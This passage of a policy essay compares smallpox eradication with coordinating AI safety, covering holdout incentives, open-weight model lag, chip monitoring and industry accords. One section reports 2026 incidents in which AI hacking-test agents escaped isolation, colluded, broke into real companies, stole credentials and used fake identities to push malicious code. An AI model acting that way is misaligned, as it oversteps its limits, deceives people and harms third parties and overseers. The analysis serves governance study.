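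Much of what is publicly known about the programme's smallpox work comes from Ken Alibek, a senior official who moved to the United States in 1992. He wrote in his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, that the Soviet leadership saw a military opportunity in the 1980 announcement of eradication, because the rest of the world was about to stop vaccinating. Historians dispute some of his claims, and a defector may have reasons to dramatise. The Soviet military had also been interested in smallpox well before 1980, so the end of vaccination cannot have been its only motive. But other evidence supports the existence of the smallpox work, and Alibek's account of the motive is plausible.

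Secrecy also affected disease reporting. In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port in Soviet Kazakhstan, and three died. The government contained the outbreak and never told the WHO, which was then asking every country for weekly reports. The outbreak became widely known only in 2002. A former Soviet health official blamed a weapons test, though others think a traveller brought the virus in.

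The Soviet Union did help eradicate smallpox, with a vaccine that worked. But a government can fully keep one part of a commitment and break another. Soviet leaders wanted to stop importing smallpox from Asia and to gain a weapon their rivals lacked. By joining every agreement, they achieved both and earned a reputation that made suspicion less likely.

The checks at the time would not have found a secret laboratory, because certification teams looked for people with rashes and scars, and such a laboratory normally produces neither. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The WHO inspects the two approved smallpox laboratories, but only to see whether they store the virus safely, and inspecting declared sites cannot show that there are no undeclared ones.

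### When breaking a commitment pays more

During the campaign, full participation by the others gave the last country more reason to join. Once everyone has stopped vaccinating, full participation can give a government that is considering a secret breach more reason to go ahead.

Suppose a hidden stock of a virus costs 10 to keep and, as a threat, is worth 30 to its owner if nobody in a rival country is immune. Its value falls in proportion to the share of people there who are protected. While the rival vaccinates and only a fifth of its people are unprotected, the stock is worth 6, which is less than it costs to keep. Once vaccination has stopped and two thirds are unprotected, the stock is worth 20, so the others' compliance has made it worth keeping.

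Emissions treaties do not have this feature. In the earlier example, a country that stopped cutting emissions saved 2.5 and lost 1, whatever the others did. A country that went on using the oral polio vaccine after the others had stopped would become more dangerous to them each year, but it would gain nothing from their exposure. It would probably be acting from caution or poor administration, so reassurance, money or a supply of injected vaccine might persuade it to stop, though none of these would have persuaded the Soviet military.

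A country gains more from cheating on an agreement when its rivals have complied by giving up a defence or a capability they could have used to respond. Schelling argued in 2009 that a world without nuclear weapons would be a nervous one because the first country to rebuild a few could gain a great advantage.

Other countries can reduce the temptation to keep a hidden stock. After 2001 the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, and the WHO keeps a reserve for countries that have none. In the example, a rival that could vaccinate quickly might cut the value of the hidden stock from 20 to below 10, making it no longer worth keeping. Smallpox is also a poor weapon for most purposes, because it could spread back to the country that released it. These limits suggest that few governments would try, but vaccine reserves cost money every year, which uses up part of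 the savings from eradication.

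## Who the weak links in AI are and what they gain

Smallpox was useful to a government only as a weapon, and a poor one, whereas a powerful AI system is useful to almost anyone who can build it. An agreement to hold such systems back would therefore ask its members to give up something valuable. Whether one refusal would defeat the agreement depends on which danger the agreement covers.

### Which dangers depend on the weakest link

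Restraint is a weakest-link good when a single AI system could harm everybody. Researchers worry, for example, that a company might lose control of a system that can copy itself to other computers, or that somebody might publish a model that helps users make a biological weapon. In either case, everyone else's caution would count for very little. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds this into an economic model of two competing AI companies. The risk of disaster in the model depends only on how far the more advanced company has moved ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. If the company that is behind slows down, the risk stays the same.

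Publishing a dangerous model would be harder to reverse than an imported infection. Botswana cleared smallpox a second time after the disease returned, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users of open-weight models can remove these guardrails.

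Accidents do not always fit the weakest-link description. Suppose ten companies each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent. If one company halves its risk, the total falls to 9.1 per cent, and if all ten do, it falls to 4.9 per cent. Each company's care counts equally, so safety here is close to a summation good.

If nine companies have each cut their risk to 0.1 per cent and the tenth has let its own rise to 5 per cent, the total is 5.9 per cent. The nine could lower the total only to 5 per cent by eliminating their remaining risk, but the tenth could lower it to 1 per cent by matching them. Restraint therefore becomes more of a weakest-link good as the gap between careful and careless companies widens, and an agreement that most companies keep but one rejects would widen that gap.

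Many everyday harms from AI, such as fraud, biased decisions and invasions of privacy, add up across companies, so each company that reduces its share does some good. But if four of five equally good models refuse to help with a scam, scammers can switch to the fifth, and the four refusals achieve little. The refusals achieve more if the fifth model is clearly worse or more expensive.

Safety research is closer to a best-shot good, because one laboratory's discovery could serve every developer. But developers would still have to use it, and most smallpox vaccine laboratories were slow to adopt Collier's freeze-drying method.

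### AI safety as a global public good

Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum noted in 2021 that some AI outcomes depend on a single actor and others on a combination of efforts, according to de Neufville's summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Later statements about AI safety as a public good have often omitted this distinction.

The best-known of these statements came from the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Venice in September 2024. Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, argued that AI's risks are global and that governments must therefore "recognize AI safety as a global public good". The magazine editor Gardels prints their statement in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

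Its three recommendations concern different kinds of good. The scientists wanted every state to adopt a minimum set of precautions, including a register of models. This treats safety as a weakest-link good. They wanted each developer to show its own government that its systems would not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission. They also wanted independent funds for safety research that would grow to a third of all spending on AI research and development. Donors' contributions to such a fund are a summation good, and its discoveries would be best-shot goods.

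*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the three kinds of public good. It classes breakthroughs in safety techniques as best-shot goods. It describes shared standards for testing AI systems as a good built up from many contributions, like the rules that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. It classes basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link goods, comparable to disease surveillance, which every country that develops or uses AI would need because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. The paper's 16 co-authors, who come from British, American, Chinese and other institutions, do not all agree with every point.

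Blomquist and colleagues also raise several doubts about calling AI safety a global public good:

- People now hold the leading developers and their governments responsible for safety, and calling it everybody's task could weaken that pressure.
- Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a government may not want to share it with a rival.
- Countries that build no advanced AI may see safety rules as a barrier to their own development. Critics of climate agreements have argued that the language of global public goods helps powerful states set the terms.
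- Companies may spend less on safety research if others expect them to give the results away.

Distinguishing between kinds of public good weakens the doubt about responsibility. If a danger depends on the weakest link, responsibility belongs to whoever could cause it, which is currently a small group. Blomquist and colleagues also suggest that a great power might gain enough from AI safety to provide it alone, much as the United States could have paid the whole international bill for smallpox. This could work for research but not for restraint, because one country's caution does not stop another country's company from building a dangerous system.

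Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that no system of rules is likely to control all AI development, and notes that people of very different politics think nobody should have such control. He would settle for "a modicum of order" among the few companies at the frontier. If he is right, an agreement on dangerous AI could at best resemble disease control, not the eradication of smallpox.

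### Who can be a weak link

Every country where people could catch smallpox was a possible weak link, and the poorest were often the most important. With AI, only those who can build or run a dangerous system can break an agreement by themselves. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimates that five to ten companies matter for frontier systems. Training such a system takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and he calculates that by 2030 the largest projects could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

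On this view, an agreement on AI would need far fewer participants than the smallpox campaign did. Most governments could ignore it without endangering anyone, unless a developer moved to their territory to escape the rules.

Belfield says his count assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computing. Methods that need less computing would weaken his case, and they have been arriving quickly. Ball expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year, and data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, support him. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took less than a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index of general capability, and GPT-5,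 released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Moonshot used about a seventeenth of the 10^26 calculations that Belfield describes as the emerging threshold for government scrutiny.

Epoch found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers, by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5. So a few months after a handful of companies reach a level of capability, anyone with enough computing power can usually run a similarly capable model. Epoch found in 2025 that models that run on consumer hardware catch up within a year.

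An agreement among the leading companies alone might therefore delay the frontier by only a few months. If they paused and the developers of open-weight models did not, the open-weight developers would catch up and then take the lead. But those developers might slow down too, because some of them train their models on the outputs of better ones, a practice called distillation, and a pause would leave them less to learn from. Epoch's figure describes a situation in which every developer is still advancing, so it is an uncertain guide to what would happen if the leaders stopped.

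Researchers also disagree about the size of the lag:

| Source | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking skill | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skill | 6 to 7 months |

The October figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks open-weight models are catching up, because it had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking skill. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged the same model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The essay *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that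 applied to Epoch's index, the lag in general capability would be closer to eight months.

Even the longest of these estimates is short compared with the decade the smallpox campaign took. A model that trails by several months can still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

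Companies that publish such models have a reasonable defence. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Another expert quoted in the article replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals. The balance between attack and defence probably depends on the danger, since a security team can repair software within days but a population cannot protect itself that quickly against a new pathogen.

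Most of the leading AI developers currently answer to either the American or the Chinese government. American companies, mainly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have the highest scores in Epoch's May data, while the strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. In August 2026 the American government told developers that its planned voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models, as Pardesi and Dey (2026) report in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the paper by Blomquist and colleagues, and Sophie Zhuang describe official pushback in China against calls for an AI slowdown. They found scepticism, but not outright rejection, among Chinese technology companies and policy experts, much as in the United States.

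Theft could add weak links that no agreement lists. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop organised criminals, let alone a capable state. A government that stole a model could run it without having trained it, and the company might not know about the theft.

### When the leading companies' own agents got out

Some of the clearest failures in 2026 came from the companies with the most money and the largest safety teams, so the weak links in AI are not necessarily small or careless developers.

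AI companies test how well their models can hack by giving them practice targets on a closed network. The models act as agents, meaning they carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Several times in 2026, they reached real systems instead. The cases below come mainly from Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* and Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026). The earliest is from The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026).

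| Company | When it happened | When it became public | What the agents entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 9 September | Real systems outside a hacking test |
| Anthropic | From April | 30 July | Three unnamed organisations |
| Google | May | 18 September | Three companies |
| OpenAI | 18 June | 24 September | A statistics website of Australia's health insurance scheme |
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | July | Hugging Face and a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs |
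| Meta | Not disclosed | 5 August | One unnamed company |

OpenAI's July case was the most serious. About 700 agents took part, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. They turned an internal software store into a message board, worked together to get around the restrictions that isolated them from the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to complete their task. OpenAI noticed only after the attack was over, and has conceded that warning signs in earlier weeks could have prompted it to act sooner. By late September it had notified more than 100 organisations its agents might have affected.

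Anthropic, Google and Meta traced their cases to tests wrongly left connected to the internet. One Anthropic model took a real company's credentials and database after mistaking the company for its practice target, while another stopped when it recognised that its target was real. A different kind of failure appeared in a test AISI ran in the summer. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented fake identities to press a software developer into accepting malicious code, and continued after the company had told it that it was dealing with real people.

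None of these companies wanted its agents to attack anybody. They resemble the countries that wanted to get rid of smallpox but couldn't, except that the companies lacked control over their own systems rather than money. An agreement could therefore fail even if every member meant to keep it. Some weak links may be firms that no government would think to invite. Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers, ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models escaped, and it called the Meta case the same problem that Anthropic had already disclosed.

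The harm was small. The Australian website, for example, held only aggregate data, and the government said the agent had not reached any personal information. Critics of the industry blame ordinary security lapses, which are easier to fix than a model that pursues its task by forbidden means. That explanation fits the three companies whose tests were wrongly connected better than it fits OpenAI, whose agents found their own way out.

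The delays in the table suggest that AI incidents are harder for outsiders to detect than smallpox, which gave people a rash their neighbours could see. Australia's government made its case public more than three months after the event. Google confirmed its cases only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them, and Anthropic's first review missed the January incident. The record probably favours companies that did not look, because a developer that never checks what its agents have done will have nothing to report. Somalia similarly appeared to have few smallpox cases while officials were hiding them. The four American companies whose failures are publicly known may therefore not be the weakest links.

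### What a holdout gains

In the earlier example, where vaccination cost 50 per person, the last country was 26.7 better off joining than staying out, and it gained nothing from the disease itself.

Barrett's model includes no private gain from holding out, but one can be added with an invented value. At the same 3 per cent discount rate, a gain of 0.8 a year for ever is worth 26.7 today, which equals the country's net benefit from eradication after it pays 40 for its own campaign. The country therefore refuses if it would gain more than 0.8 a year by keeping the disease. That is only 40 per cent of the 2 a year that the disease costs it, so a fairly small reward can turn a willing participant into a holdout. At a gain of 1 a year, the country would lose 6.7 by taking part, and the nine others could cover that loss with about 0.74 each. At a gain of 10 a year, they would have to pay about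 34 each, nearly as much as the 40 that each had spent on its own campaign.

Smallpox offered almost no such gain, and no economy grew faster because it was circulating. A few people profited from obstruction, as when Somalia's health minister tried to raise the price of a search, and the Soviet military wanted the virus as a weapon.

AI developers are in a very different position. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) describes how private rewards favour speed, because the first company to offer something new gains customers and bargaining power. Caution benefits everybody, but whoever slows down bears the losses. Mengesha therefore expects free riding and holdouts.

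Rivals' restraint can make holding out more rewarding still. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's yearly profit is

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here e is the constant of about 2.718, α (not Barrett's α) measures how much a company's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers that profit. The table uses invented values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, and both companies start at a capability of 0, where each earns 1. It shows one company's profit after each has either advanced by one unit or paused.

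| | Rival advances | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Company advances | 1.11 | 1.35 |
| Company pauses | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Advancing adds 0.29 to the company's profit if the rival also advances and 0.35 if the rival pauses, so a lead is worth more when others hold back. There was no similar gain in disease eradication, because a country did not become richer by being the last one with smallpox. The closest parallel is a secret stock of smallpox weapons, which becomes more valuable as other countries stop vaccinating.

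The number of members also matters. Suppose, in the example of the last country, that holding out brings 0.1 a year for each rival that has given up its own system. The country would gain 0.7 by holding out against seven rivals, and would join, but it would gain 0.9 against nine, and would refuse. A larger agreement would then be harder to complete, whereas the number of countries made no difference in Barrett's model.

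Governments face a similar temptation. Blomquist and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each state hesitates to invest in safety because a competitor might instead spend its money on offensive AI or on gaining an economic advantage. A state that values AI mainly for military use may gain more from others' restraint than a company would, because a lead in weapons is worth most against an unprepared rival.

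Some companies have planned for a rival's refusal. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without them. This is understandable, since keeping the safeguards would then lose the company business without making the world safer. But if every developer had the same rule, the least careful one would set the standard for all, like the lowest dyke on Hirshleifer's island.

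### Why a holdout might still hold back

The main objection to this pessimistic account is that whoever breaks the agreement also suffers the catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, whichever one caused it, so they sometimes hold back even though neither cares about the public.

Suppose a company that races advances by one unit of capability a year, while the safety threshold rises by half a unit. With the same α and β, if two companies both race, their profits grow by about 10 per cent a year. If both advance only as fast as the safety threshold rises, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year and there is no risk of disaster. So if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 5 per cent a year, each company is better off when both slow down.

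Two companies that share an interest in slowing down might still each want to get ahead while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh find that both companies race when the risk is low. When the risk is high, slowing down is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both outcomes are equilibria, and each company slows down only if it expects the other to. That is a coordination game like smallpox eradication, and mutual assurance could solve it. Faster safety research and more patient companies both make slowing down easier to sustain.

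Secrecy also matters in the model, because a company that can develop a system for some time before its rival finds out can build a larger lead before the rival responds, and so gains more from breaking the agreement. AI companies usually have more advanced systems in-house than the ones they sell. The 2026 incidents suggest that outsiders can take months to learn even about events that affect them directly.

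The objection's force depends on how large each developer thinks the risk is. Suppose a company earns 1 a year while everyone waits, and could earn 1.35 a year by going ahead alone. If it discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year, waiting is worth 10 today. Going ahead is worth 1.35 divided by the sum of the discount rate and the yearly risk of disaster, which also comes to 10 if the risk is 3.5 per cent. A company that thinks the risk is 5 per cent will wait, and one that thinks it is 2 per cent will go ahead. If ten companies make their own estimates, the most optimistic one decides what happens to everybody. Governments deciding about smallpox had less of this problem because they could count the deaths.

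Mengesha cites a related finding from climate cooperation experiments. When players did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, their joint investment in avoiding it collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Nobody knows what level of AI capability would be catastrophic, or whether such a level exists.

The damage may also fall short of a catastrophe that ruins everyone equally. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares the danger to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry by destroying public trust. If that developer earned a tenth of the industry's profits, it would bear about a tenth of the industry's loss, and its competitors would bear the rest. Even in the worst case, a company can lose only its own future profits, a tiny part of what a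 global disaster would cost. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if companies took those wider losses into account.

There is some evidence that companies respond to danger without an agreement. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI paused training its most advanced models in September 2026 and delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' safety concerns. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI laboratory and Elon Musk's companies voiced support. Their motives are hard to separate. OpenAI was also facing demands from state attorneys general to preserve its records, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government rules on pacing could mainly protect the profits of leading companies. A developer that is four months behind may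 see a call to slow down as a request to stay behind.

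## Which methods of the campaigns could work for AI

A developer that has fallen behind is unlikely to slow down just because the leaders ask it to. The smallpox and polio campaigns did more than ask reluctant or struggling countries to take part. They supplied vaccine and staff, gave every government the same goal and sent outsiders to check the results. Researchers and officials have proposed a version of each method for AI.

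### Help for those who cannot manage alone

Many governments would find it hard to supervise AI even if they wanted to. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by researchers in Beijing with contributors from several countries, rates the readiness of 24 countries at the end of August. Most had set up institutions to deal with AI but were weaker at testing systems and verifying that developers followed the rules. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The ratings rest on public documents, which can make a government's performance look better than it is, as official vaccination figures did in Karachi.

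Money and training could help governments that want to take part in an AI agreement but lack the means, just as good vaccine helped Kenya and Tanzania, which wanted to end smallpox and lacked only the means. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would give poorer countries access to advanced AI. They base it on Gavi and the Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Gavi combines the vaccine orders of many poorer countries to get lower prices from manufacturers, and each country pays a larger share as it grows richer. A Collaborative could buy access to AI models in the same way.

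Ho and colleagues see two obstacles. Many societies lack the computing power and trained people to use such systems, and the technology's dangerous uses limit how widely the Collaborative could distribute it. A model that helps chemists find drugs may also help someone find a poison, whereas a health ministry can do little harm with smallpox vaccine.

The Collaborative could reduce this danger by keeping the models on its own computers and cutting off anyone who misused them. Ho and colleagues also compare the Collaborative with the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The bank holds uranium for power stations, so a country that fears losing its supplier has less reason to build an enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. Reliable access to a shared model might likewise persuade a government that it does not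 need its own.

The United Nations' plans put skills before access. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all member states, and chose Geneva in July 2026 for the first full meeting. Its subjects include help for countries that lack the capacity to build or govern AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) notes that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had reported on ways to pay for this help with voluntary contributions. In February 2026 he asked for $3 billion, nearly as much as the polio campaign would spend in four years at its 2026 level. The Dialogue is a place for governments to talk and has no fund of its own. The World Health Assembly endorsed smallpox eradication on similar terms in 1959, and the campaign was short of money for years.

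The Collaborative could work faster than the UN plans, because a country can use a model before it has trained its own experts, but the UN plans carry less risk of misuse. Neither would do much to prevent a catastrophe unless part of the money paid for people who can test AI systems. Most of the countries that would receive the money do not build dangerous systems, so the better reason to help them now is that some host data centres and others may be able to build such systems later. A cheap first step would be to share testing tools and standard methods, as the World Internet Conference recommends. The WHO's manual on vaccine production gave similar help to laboratories that wanted to make good vaccine but did not know how.

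Some of the richest developers need help too, as their escaped agents showed in 2026. Belfield expects companies to need advice from their own country's intelligence agencies to keep foreign states from stealing their models. This resembles the assistance given in the smallpox campaign, because the company wants the result. Such help would rarely cross borders, though, because an American agency that helped secure a Chinese laboratory would learn how to break into it.

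### What could move a capable holdout

Assistance does not help when a developer could already hold back but prefers not to. Ho and colleagues suggest that a share in advanced AI or its benefits could draw states into an agreement, though they are more tentative about this than about their other proposals.

Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula shows why sharing might help. With the earlier values, a company that pauses while its rival advances earns 0.82, and the rival earns 1.35. If the rival had to share its advance, both companies would have a capability of 1 and earn e^(0.3 − 0.2), or about 1.11, each. The company that paused would no longer lose by pausing, and the rival's gain from advancing would shrink from 0.35 to 0.11.

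Sharing makes waiting safer, but the rival would still gain by going ahead, earning 1.11 instead of the 1.00 that each earns if both pause. Each advance would also put the same dangerous system in two companies' hands. Members could instead share only the proceeds, such as income or new medicines, but a holdout with much to gain would be expensive to satisfy. Voters who show little interest in paying for polio vaccination would be unlikely to welcome payments to a rich rival.

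Belfield would make access to advanced chips the main reward for taking part. Within a country, only developers that accepted oversight could accumulate enough chips for the largest training runs. Between countries, a Secure Chips Agreement would let a state import the best chips only if an International AI Agency had certified its rules for frontier developers. He models the agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises civil nuclear technology to states that agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. A state that refused to take part would lose the means to build a dangerous system, which withholding a cash payment would not achieve. Few sellers would have to cooperate, because a handful of companies control several steps in making the chips.

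American policy in 2026 shows how far governments are from such a bargain. The best chip China is allowed to buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes another rule, announced on 16 November, to stop Chinese firms from using better chips in data centres abroad. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

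An incentive works only if the other side can earn it. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, says that American laboratories must keep their lead over China, so China could not obtain better chips by supervising its developers more strictly. President Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. China would then get access by waiting, whatever it did about safety.

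The reward may also be losing its value. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to make its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. The World Internet Conference argues that export controls have not stopped AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate. The weak demand for H200s gives this view some support, though a report from Beijing could be expected to take it. Smuggling further weakens the incentive. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, has admitted to the US Senate that smugglers obtained some of its chips, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). If Bessent is right about the gap, an offer of chips in return for safeguards would still be worth a good deal to China now, but less each year.

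Access to the best models could be a reward too. Ho and colleagues expect developers to hesitate before exporting powerful AI to countries with poor rules, and a group of states could agree to make adequate rules a condition of export. But a country refused access could run an open-weight model a few months behind the best, so the offer would appeal mainly to users who need the latest system.

Sanctions are the remaining option, and inside a country they are more promising than anything the smallpox campaign had, because a state can punish a company, whereas the WHO could not punish a state. In Belfield's scheme, a government would halt training runs that broke the rules and could penalise the developers and data centres responsible. This works only where the government wants to use its power. When the American administration published its agreement with AI companies in September, the vice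 president praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

In Barrett's prisoner's dilemma between states, cooperation requires enforcement, and Klepac and colleagues found that a threat of travel restrictions could hold a vaccination agreement together. That threat was believable partly because closing a border also protects the country that closes it. A threat to cut off trade with China or the United States would be less believable, because doing so would be very costly for whoever did it. Ho and colleagues point to a gentler precedent, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and lists countries with weak controls, making banks wary of them. This method works better on small economies that need foreign banks than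 on the two largest economies. Any penalty also gives a government a reason to hide its failures, as when Somali officials concealed smallpox merely to avoid the stigma of being the last country with the disease.

### The search for a line as clear as zero cases

An AI agreement would need a goal as easy to understand and check as zero smallpox cases. The best-known candidate is a limit on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Belfield discusses a limit of 10^26. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, so a government could act before the system exists, whereas dangerous capabilities often become apparent only after training. The limit would also affect only the few companies that train on that scale, perhaps once or twice a year.

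A compute threshold is a poor measure of danger. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with far less compute than the threshold, and the World Internet Conference defines frontier AI without any compute threshold. The threshold would also have to change over time, unlike the eradication campaigns' target of zero cases. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a capability that takes 10^26 calculations today would take 10^25 in two years and 10^24 in four, so a threshold meant to catch the same capability would have to keep falling. Belfield expects the threshold to rise instead, so that it covers only the few largest systems.

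A ban on defined capabilities would more directly target what people fear. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines, such as AI systems copying themselves without permission. The largest AI companies already use capability thresholds, but each has its own, so these cannot serve as one focal point. Mengesha lists Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical ratings and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Nuclear regulators solved a similar problem with a standard IAEA vocabulary for incidents, which avoids arguments over terms during an emergency.

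AI incidents are harder to classify than reactor accidents. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers and then fails to improve itself. Governments might agree that it had crossed a threshold but disagree about how alarmed to be. Testers also cannot prove that a capability is absent, because they may not have found the right way to bring it out. Smallpox searchers could not prove absence either. However, two years without a case was strong evidence that the virus was gone, while no waiting period would give similar reassurance about an AI system.

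Since nobody can yet say where the danger begins, Mengesha suggests that the parties tell one another what they would do if something went wrong. He thinks cooperation breaks down partly because each party doubts that the others will act. He proposes that a public authority run a registry with a library of possible emergencies. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of infrastructure such as power grids, and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would trigger a response, what they would do and what they would spend. A company might post a bond and lose it if it failed to act, while good plans could earn it lighter regulation or access to public computing.

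If companies filed plans, each could predict what the others would do, which is the most useful function of a focal point. But companies like to keep their options open, as Mengesha acknowledges, so they would have reason to file vague plans. Unless a company also posted a bond, its plan would be about as weak a commitment as a country's vote in the World Health Assembly.

### Checking for something with no rash

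Smallpox left visible marks on its victims' faces, and even polio can be detected in sewage. A dangerous AI training run has no visible signs that a neighbour could report, so most proposals rely on detecting the equipment it needs. The largest sites would be hard to hide. Belfield estimates that the largest run possible by 2030 would take tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

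Belfield proposes introducing chip monitoring in steps. Each advanced chip would get a unique number in a register. Officials would record every change of owner and audit chips at random, and later chips could contain features that report their location. Data centres would send auditors anonymised usage reports. Auditors could also send a cryptographic puzzle to a chip that its owner had declared idle. A chip that did not return the solution in time might be in use for an undeclared training run.

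Checking a small random sample of chips can be quite effective. Suppose a company has declared 100,000 chips idle and is secretly using 1,000 of them. If auditors send puzzles to 300 chips chosen at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the 1,000. But the auditors learn only whether a chip is busy, and its owner could claim that it was serving customers. Like the part of Borno that health workers could not enter, unregistered chips are out of the auditors' reach, and checking the registered chips more often would not find them.

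Smaller training runs would also escape attention, and efficient developers need less and less equipment. Monitoring chips therefore works best for the dangers that depend most on scale.

By late 2026, international checks on AI training were still largely proposals. The American rule of 16 November governs where chips go and who may rent them, but sets up no international checks on what their users train. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring to be very difficult across the main geopolitical divides, and think it more feasible among smaller rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union backed smallpox eradication without admitting each other's inspectors to secret sites. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement between the two countries would probably have to begin with such inspections.

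### Outside auditors and the White House accord

Auditors inside companies might see what satellites and chip registers cannot. On 29 September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed an accord with the White House. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. On 3 December officials and companies met to set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

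- 31 December 2026: Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls, including some that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
- 31 January 2027: Each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the accord.

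The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. Folha de Pernambuco reports that the companies stressed the need to develop standards for auditing such controls, which suggests they do not yet have good ones. The laboratories that tested smallpox vaccine knew what potency to require, but even a diligent AI auditor may at first be able to say only whether a company follows its own procedures.

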